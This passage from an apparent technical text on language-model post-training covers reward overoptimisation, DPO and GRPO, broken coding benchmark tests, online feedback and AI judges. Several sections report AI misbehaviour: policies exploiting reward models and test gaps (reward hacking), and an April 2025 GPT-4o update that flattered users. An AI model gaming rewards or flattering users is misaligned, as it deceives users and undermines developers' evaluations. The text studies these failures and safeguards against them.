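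They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a penalty for leaving the initial model. The other was best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy at all: it writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured the distance from the initial policy by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a and b in place of the paper's symbols, the gold score R followed these curves:

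$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In both curves, a describes the initial gain and b how quickly errors offset it. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the zero point, the gold model scores the policy lower than before optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

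Larger proxies and more data both delayed the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped considerably, but four passes over the same data made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training, though it didn't overoptimise more. For a given distance from the initial model, the penalty on divergence raised the proxy's score without measurably improving the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

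Their analysis also separates random errors from more serious ones. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but by half as much as the scores rise. Quality can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates some answers, like the third answer in the example.

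### Does leaving out the reward model avoid the problem?

DPO-trained policies go through the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only choose among finished answers. The decline can begin before training has completed one pass over the data.

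One cause is that the preference data has very few comparisons for some answers. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) consider a dataset with many comparisons of a good answer and only one that includes a bad answer. If the true rewards differ by one point, people following the Bradley–Terry model will choose the worse answer 27% of the time. If they do so in that single comparison, DPO has no other data to correct the error. They also prove that, in a case with three possible answers, DPO and several variants end up clearly worse than the best available policy at least 10% of the time, however large the dataset. This can happen even when the policy stays close to the initial model, so the usual penalty for moving away from that model doesn't prevent it.

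Labels from a program largely avoid this kind of accident because the program's mistakes are consistent rather than random. That consistency also means that more data doesn't average the mistakes out.

More human-labelled comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this effect in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by repeating the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they used best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

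This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The exact formula is less certain, because log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the researchers made the labels noisy.

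Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2M)) above average. A policy limited to a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies, so more optimisation helps only if there is enough data to support it. K should grow with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only about 0.7.

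Neither experiment used people as the gold standard. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They added comparisons by adding prompts, so their result partly measures the benefit of more varied prompts.

### When tests reject good work

Programs that check answers sometimes pass bad ones and sometimes fail good ones, and the best-documented recent case is of good answers failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the benchmark used in the *SWE-RM* experiment. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real fault in an open-source project. The model sees the code and a description of the fault, but not the tests, and its solution counts only if it passes every test.

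The auditors took the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular implementation. One problem asked for a tool to read type hints, and its tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned. A correct solution with a different function name failed.
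- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

In its summary, OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but in the detailed section it describes problems in "test design and/or problem description". The difference is small in practice, since a model that does exactly what the description asks can fail either way. The selection of problems matters more, because the auditors looked only at those that o3 often failed, where we would expect more broken tests. The faulty problems they found make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and they don't give a rate for the other 362 problems.

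This audit covered a benchmark, but developers train on similar tests. With DPO, a correct solution that fails would become the rejected answer in a preference pair, and the policy would learn to avoid it. If the tests require a function name that the task description doesn't mention, a policy can pass only by guessing the name or already knowing it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the later software version that introduced it. The model had evidently learned about that version during training.

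OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

Answer matchers for mathematics have a similar weakness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, and do so more as the policy gets stronger. A developer may therefore see progress level off because of the checker rather than the model.

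### Are programs harder to exploit than reward models?

Many developers believe that learned rewards are easier to exploit than rule-based ones, and DeepSeek kept them out of R1's reasoning training partly for this reason. *From Accuracy to Robustness* supports this view for mathematics. It compared rule-based checkers with neural networks that judge whether a final answer is correct. The networks were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but policies learned to exploit them during training, so the reward rose without a matching improvement in real performance. Networks that directly classified an answer as right or wrong were much harder to exploit than those that wrote out a judgement.

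A pass/fail score also offers some protection against exploits, because no answer can score above 1. Suppose that on one problem a policy writes a correct solution 30% of the time, passes by exploiting a gap in the tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. The penalised objective raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so correct solutions still outnumber exploits by 30 to 1 after training, even with a very small penalty. With a reward model, an overrated answer can score higher than every good answer and come to dominate the policy's output, as it did in the three-answer example.

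The protection disappears on problems the policy rarely solves. If the policy writes a correct solution 0.1% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time, ten out of eleven passing answers are exploits, and strong optimisation makes nearly every answer pass. This calculation treats each problem separately, but in a real network, a habit learned on hard problems can spread to easier ones. Tests that reject correct solutions make this more likely, because they lower the share of correct solutions among passing answers. Faulty programs passed the tests in the experiment by Nechnech and colleagues, which shows that gaps in tests are common enough for this to matter.

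The protection also depends on having a single pass/fail score. Developers often add rewards for format, length or tool use, and the policy can then raise the total without getting more answers right. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on Verma's own experiments with programmatic rewards, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This one run shows that a score computed by a program can be overoptimised like any other, though not how often that happens.

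The claim is therefore reasonable for an answer matcher with a reliable reference answer, weaker for test suites, and weaker still for sums of several automatic scores.

### Safeguards

The most basic safeguard is to evaluate the policy with something that had no part in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends human judgements on held-out answers, adversarial prompts (written to provoke failures), safety tests and calibration checks. If the training score keeps rising while these results stall, the developer should stop training or return to an earlier version of the policy.

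The held-out check needs to be a different kind of check from the training score, because two similar checks can miss the same errors. For example, a second test suite by the same programmer may omit the same cases. In the experiment with hospital discharge summaries, the measured improvement was much larger with the checker used in training than with GPT-4o.

It also needs enough examples. Verma describes a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500, so the smaller test can easily rank the wrong version first.

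Combining signals can help, but how a developer combines them matters. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and good style earns up to 1 more. If the developer adds the two, a polished wrong answer can score as much as a plain correct one. Awarding style points only to correct answers leaves the wrong answer with zero. Verma recommends this kind of gate when a policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts. A reward model trained on people's comparisons could supply the style points, while the program checks which answers are eligible for them.

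When rule-based answer matchers reject too many correct answers, *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends combining the rules with a neural checker. A developer could run the checker only on answers the rules have rejected. This recovers correct answers in unusual notation and limits, but doesn't eliminate, the policy's opportunities to exploit the checker. Where the rules alone reliably accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, the paper advises using only the rules.

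People still have to inspect answers to find what the automatic checks missed. Random samples usually reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If 1% of passing answers are exploits, a reader who examines 100 randomly chosen passing answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one exploit, and needs to examine about 300 for a 95% chance. Even careful inspection can miss many faults. Before SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024, three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the same kinds of fault that the later audit found.

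The later audit was better targeted because it started with the problems that a strong model kept failing. A developer can use the same method on training data to find tests that reject correct work. To find tests that accept bad work, reviewers can start with the problems that the policy passes unexpectedly often, like the 31 that GPT-5.2 passed even though they looked almost impossible.

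## What is online feedback, and which part of it can a program supply?

Training changes the answers a policy writes, so judgements collected before training may be barely relevant to the answers it writes later. The usual remedy is online feedback, which combines new answers from the current policy with new human judgements of those answers. A pipeline can have one without the other.

Suppose that after several rounds of training, the policy writes eight goldfish poems, and seven are versions of "Goldfish go. Goldfish go. Goldfish go." All eight pass the letter-g check, so the program returns 1 for each. That leaves no preference pair, and the prompt no longer affects training. A reader who saw these poems would object to the repetition, but her labels from the first round might not help much, because few of those poems were repetitive.

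A program can score new answers as often as the developer likes, which mainly takes computing time to generate the answers. It can't supply a person's reaction to a fault that its code doesn't check. A reward model falls between a program and a person, since it scores new answers using people's preferences among older ones.

### What goes wrong with old pairs

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while online training keeps sampling new ones from the policy. The DPO loss on a fixed pair depends only on its two answers, so the policy can drift towards answers that no pair covers.

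Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a minimal example. The reference model writes answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never writes answer 3. The only preference pair prefers answer 1 to answer 2. If the policy writes them with probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches its minimum whenever b is 0 and a is not. A policy that writes answer 1 in 10% of cases and answer 3 in 90% therefore has the same loss as one that always writes answer 1. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty can't produce the first policy, because the penalty for writing an answer that the reference model never writes is infinite.

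Real language models give every answer some probability, so the penalty discourages such answers but doesn't rule them out. Reinforcement learning still samples them and applies the penalty, whereas offline DPO never trains on them. In a slightly larger toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama 2 7B, which they trained on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. After DPO on the existing pairs, the model gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning it first on safe answers from the dataset, which brought its own answers closer to those in the pairs, raised the figure to 71.8%. They then had this fine-tuned model write new answers and used a learned reward model to label them. One round of DPO on the new pairs gave 86.7%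 safe answers, and a second gave 99.7%, but the model remained much less helpful than one trained with PPO.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether online training works better simply because it covers more answers, and mostly rejected that explanation. A model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters, much as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on overoptimisation, and labelled the pairs in four public datasets. The researchers trained one policy directly on those pairs, using the IPO loss. For the other, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then had the policy keep writing new answers for that model to judge.

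The online policy thus had no extra information about the simulated raters' preferences. It still generally did better than the offline policy at the same distance from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. This is encouraging for an automatic pipeline because it shows that fresh answers can help even without new judgements from the original source.

To test the coverage explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that the online run had produced, shuffled them, and trained another policy on the result. This policy saw the same answers as the online one, in a different order. On three of the four datasets, it did little better than the policy trained on the original pairs. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it nearly matched the online policy. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply with enough shuffling.

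Using better answers didn't solve the problem either. When both answers in each pair came from the fully trained online policy, a new offline policy barely improved on its starting point. It improved more when at least one answer came from the model at the start of training. A pair seems most useful when it contains an answer the policy might currently write. Even an excellent answer can be of little help if the policy would almost never write it.

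When used to judge the original pairs, the offline policies picked the winner 60–70% of the time and the online policies less than half the time, but the online policies wrote better answers. Offline training had often lowered the probability of both answers in a pair, the problem that Lambert describes in DPO, so the offline policies could identify the winner without becoming more likely to write it.

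The results partly depend on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the winning answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so coverage probably mattered more with that loss. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online training but didn't close it. All the policies were T5 models, an older family, and no human judged the answers.

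### GRPO: comparing each answer with its group

Online training doesn't require preference pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, trains directly on the scores of a group of new answers to the same prompt.

PPO usually relies on a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and makes answers more probable if they do better than the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. For N answers with scores r₁ to r_N, the advantage of answer i is

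$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

In the first batch of goldfish poems, three passed and five failed, so the average score was 0.375. Each passing poem has an advantage of 0.625 and each failing poem an advantage of −0.375. The version that Mroueh analysed also divides by the spread of the scores, which gives advantages of about 1.29 and −0.77.

Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the update then changes the parameters θ in the direction

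$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient ∇ log π points towards parameters that make an answer more probable, so a positive advantage raises that answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. If seven of the eight poems pass, each of the seven gets an advantage of 0.125 and the one failure gets −0.875. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, as with DPO. GRPO doesn't turn the scores into fixed "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so it avoids the infinite target gap that DPO has with a pass/fail check.

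The formula assumes that the answers come from the current policy. To save computing time, a developer may make several updates on one batch, but the answers then become slightly out of date as the policy changes. GRPO uses a correction from PPO that weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, and limits how much that ratio can affect the update. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the proof behind PPO's correction doesn't carry over to GRPO, which scores whole answers. They made just one update per batch in their experiments.

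### How fresh do the answers need to be?

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested training that falls between offline and online. One copy of the model wrote answers and another learned from them. The researchers never updated the writing copy in offline training, updated it after every step in online training, and updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps in what they call semi-online training. The offline answers came from the starting model, so any disadvantage of offline training came from the learning copy's drift during training, not from using another model's answers.

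The starting model and the answer matcher were the same as in their transfer experiment between mathematics and chat. The first table gives accuracy in per cent after training on mathematics problems. NuminaMath is a held-out set of problems from the same source as the training data.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
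| DPO, new answers every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improved MATH500 scores by a bit more than half as much as online DPO did. Every method that used answers written during training did better than offline DPO, and the differences among those methods are too small to rank them. An update every 100 steps was enough for the copy of the model that writes the answers.

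The online and semi-online DPO runs also updated the reference model during training, while the offline run kept it fixed. The penalty therefore held the offline policy closer to its starting point, which may account for some of the gap.

The chat experiments are cleaner in this respect because the reference model stayed fixed in all of them. They used the 1,000 prompts and the reward model from the chat-only version of the transfer experiment. Two language models then judged the results separately.

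| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new answers every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

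Fresh answers have a large advantage here too, though its size depends on the judge. Offline DPO gained 26 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge but only 7 with GPT-4o. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored 5 points above GRPO with GPT-4 as the judge and 4 points below it with GPT-4o. Updating the writing copy every 100 steps made training unstable with these settings. There were only 1,000 prompts, and the policy had already gone through all of them after about 32 steps.

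A developer can therefore generate answers in large batches, on separate machines, and still get most of the benefit of online training. Using more answers per prompt also helped little. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained DPO on every pairing of correct and incorrect answers, instead of one random pair per prompt, the results hardly changed. Increasing GRPO's group size from 4 answers to 8 raised accuracy on MATH500 from 55.7% to 58.1%, but with 12 answers accuracy was 57.6%.

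Earlier results on code were much less favourable to DPO. Xu and colleagues had Code Llama write five programs for each programming problem in the APPS dataset, labelled them using test cases, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with iterated DPO. This lowered the share of introductory problems that the 34-billion-parameter version solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 34.2%, whereas PPO, with the same tests as its reward, raised it to 44.4%. On the harder CodeContests problems, offline DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs reduced the success rate to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code.

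These results are hard to reconcile with the close match between online DPO and GRPO in mathematics. The tasks, models and pairs all differ. For many problems, none of the five programs passed, so Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, which made those pairs only half on-policy. PPO also needed a lot of tuning. With small batches and without two other adjustments, it lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems to 18.0%, worse than any version of DPO they tried on that test.

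### Changes in length and variety

Fresh answers can also increase the effect of a fault in the score, because the policy keeps finding new answers that benefit from it. In the mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues sometimes saw answers shrink drastically while accuracy on held-out problems fell. At the start, the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so the program's labels favoured short answers, as they did with the goldfish poems. The collapse was more likely when the reference model stayed fixed and training went faster. In stable runs, answers gradually became longer.

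In the chat experiments, answers generally got longer because the reward model gave long ones higher scores. The researchers did not change the training score to correct for this, but afterwards chose the saved version of the policy with the best length-adjusted reward.

The policy's answers also became less varied, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when the model is certain of the next one. In mathematics, entropy fell substantially in every run with fresh answers, whether the algorithm was DPO or GRPO. It appeared not to fall in offline training, but that measurement used answers from the starting model, so it could have missed a similar change in the trained policy. In chat, entropy fell less.

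A loss of variety limits what the model can learn in later rounds, because nearly identical attempts at a problem will probably all pass or all fail. The researchers tried rewarding higher entropy directly, but couldn't find a setting that kept entropy stable throughout training.

### Repeated rounds of human comparison

Human feedback also needs refreshing because a reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy improves and starts to write answers better than any in the comparisons. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that the reward model first learns from the answers of an untrained or lightly trained policy, and most of these answers are not very good. Developers can respond by repeating the last two stages of InstructGPT's pipeline, starting with human comparisons of the new answers.

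Anthropic's researchers did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the last one. Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers, which would have left crowdworkers with less to compare, so the researchers showed them answers from several versions of the model at once.

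The researchers also tested whether the new comparisons helped. One model with 52 billion parameters learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. Another learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly among answers from early models, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from policies already trained with human feedback. All other training settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

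This is better evidence for fresh human judgements than the experiments with simulated raters, because people both labelled the answers and evaluated the result. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the judgements, since each policy also trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons.

Later comparisons are harder to learn from. The final reward model in the Anthropic project predicted people's choices 74% of the time for early answers, 70% for the best-of-several answers and 67% for answers from the trained policies. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and annotators described far more pairs as nearly equal in quality as the model improved.

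Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judging a close pair reliably can take many more people. If two answers' scores differ by one point, 73% of people choose the better one, and a majority vote among about ten people picks it 95% of the time. If the scores differ by 0.2 points, only 55% choose the better one, and the same reliability takes about 270 people. A reward model doesn't need a reliable verdict on every pair because it learns from many pairs at once, but a near-tie still provides much less information.

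Developers can keep using old comparisons. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators compared answers from the latest models after each round and sometimes edited the better one. Meta then trained the reward model on all the comparisons to date, but used only the most recent batches for DPO. This makes sense given the earlier experiments, because a reward model benefits from training on bad answers as well as good ones, while DPO learns more from answers close to those the policy currently writes.

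### Learning from users' conversations

Users, like paid annotators, react to a model's answers. They ask for corrections, repeat their questions or click a rating button while trying to get something done.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such reactions in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of user messages as repeating a request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth message in a conversation, 83% of user messages were repeated requests with feedback, perhaps because the longest conversations are often those where something went wrong.

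In one method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrites an unsatisfactory answer to fit the user's follow-up message. The rewrite becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. The policy then trains on these pairs with DPO. The training data also includes a short description of the user's preferences, which a language model infers from earlier conversations.

OpenAI's o3 model estimated whether users would prefer the policy's answers to ChatGPT's original ones. The policy's win rate rose from 32.5% before training to 52.0% after. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing what the user had said, the win rate reached 46.3%. So most of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback, which added almost 6 points. In a separate study, ten participants preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 72.6% of the time.

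Users' messages were too noisy to use unfiltered, because some contained harmful requests or contradicted what the user had asked for earlier. Jin and colleagues gained 23.4 points on this evaluation with filtering, which relied on reward models, but only 2.5 without it. Their method therefore still needed a trained reward model, even with human reactions from real conversations.

The study wasn't truly online either. It used a fixed collection of conversations in which users had reacted to ChatGPT's answers. The researchers replaced those answers with Llama's to avoid training on another company's model, so the feedback in each pair referred to a different text from the one marked as rejected. Jin and colleagues expect that a deployed model that kept learning from its own users would improve much more, but they didn't test this.

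### GPT-4o: when live feedback rewarded flattery

OpenAI had a deployed model and real users' reactions to it. In April 2025, the company released an update that it had to withdraw within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened.

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

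The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

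A small change in the weight given to each reward can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid answer leads by 0.1. If they make up 40%, it trails by 0.2. With a penalty β of 0.1 and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, the best policy's share of candid answers falls from 73% to 12%. These invented numbers show how a reward that seemed harmless when tested alone could change the model's behaviour when combined with others.

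Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and its published guidelines discouraged it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reactions, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

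The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent of the training signal.

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the ratings. It is therefore unclear from this case how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

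OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let some users volunteer to test models before release. Human feedback had probably helped to cause the fault, but it also helped to reveal it, since users' reactions were among the signals OpenAI monitored over that weekend. OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process only after people had used the model and complained, though such tests can run automatically on every later version.

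## Can AI judges, rubrics or ready-made reward models replace the missing human labels?

Human comparisons cost money, take weeks to collect and can mislead, as users' ratings probably did with GPT-4o. Developers therefore often use a model to judge answers instead. They can ask an AI judge to compare or score answers, give that judge a rubric (a list of criteria to apply one at a time), or use a reward model that another team has trained.

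An AI judge, a rubric or a ready-made reward model could rank the two goldfish poems that both pass the letter-g check, and could keep ranking new poems throughout training. But nobody would have read the new poems, so the rankings would come from judgements people made earlier about other texts, often for another purpose.

Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. How well this works depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how the differences affect training.

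### A constitution in place of harmlessness labels

Training on AI judgements began at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. They wrote a list of short principles, which they called a constitution, and trained the assistant in two stages, each with its own set of 16 principles.

In the first stage, a model that was already helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, then advised against hacking in its rewrite because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewrites.

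In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A judge model compared them using a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the researchers used to train a reward model. The rest of the pipeline was ordinary reinforcement learning.

The method replaced one kind of human label but kept the others. The reward model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the model that wrote the criticisms had already been trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts.

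Crowdworkers then talked with the finished models and compared their answers. At the same level of helpfulness, they found the model trained on AI labels less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on AI labels also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that".

That comparison was a little unfair to the model trained on human labels. The people who supplied those labels had chosen the more harmless answer, which was often the evasive one. In the final test, crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained the model's objections, so they judged the older model by a standard missing from its training labels. Still, the mismatch shows a practical advantage of written principles. Bai and colleagues could change the standard by editing a few sentences, whereas changing it in the human data would have meant collecting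 new labels.

Too much training also led to overoptimisation here. The model became too harsh towards users and added stock reassurances, such as telling them they were "valued", to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

The judge's labels were also overconfident when it reasoned in writing before choosing, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of at most about 0.4 points between the two answers' scores. Labels from a programmatic evaluator are even more overconfident.

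### AI labels and human labels on the same answers

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI labels more directly. They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and had people judge the results.

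| Task | What people judged | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | How often they preferred the policy to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | The same | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Share of harmless answers (64% before training) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result differed significantly from a tie. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

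To label a pair, the judge received both answers, numbered 1 and 2, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each number. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives the better of two goldfish poems 80% when it comes first and 60% when second, the label is 70%.

For summaries, the judge agreed with the human labels 78% of the time. People agreed with each other 73–77% of the time on the same dataset, but Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, and those are presumably easier. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge's best agreement rates were 69% and 72%.

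Agreement depended strongly on the judge's size. On summaries it fell to 74% with a smaller PaLM 2 and to 63% with the smallest. Yet people preferred the policy trained on the smallest judge's labels to the starting model 68% of the time. That was 3 points less than with the largest judge, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A judge that is wrong on more than a third of pairs can be nearly as useful, possibly because many of its errors are random. If a judge picks the better answer 63% of the time and its mistakes follow no pattern, its labels still favour the better answer on average. A reward model trained on thousands of these pairs can then recover the correct ranking, although its scores will be too close together. Averaging would not remove errors that follow a pattern, such as always preferring the longer answer.

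The AI labels also depended partly on human ones. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of prompting the judge and chose the one that agreed best with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. For summaries, adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77% to 70%. A developer without human comparisons would have had to guess which prompt was best.

The researchers also tried using the judge's scores directly as the reward, without training a reward model. The judge gave a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the weighted average to get the reward. For example, probabilities of 20% for a score of 6, 50% for 7 and 30% for 8 give an average of 7.1 before rescaling. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge. This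 may be because the reward model had learned only from the starting model's answers and became less reliable as the policy changed.

### LLM-jp-4: filtering the judge's scores

Developers now build preference pairs with an AI judge, as in the Japanese project described in *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026). The project openly released two models with about 9 and 32 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained both with DPO and without reinforcement learning.

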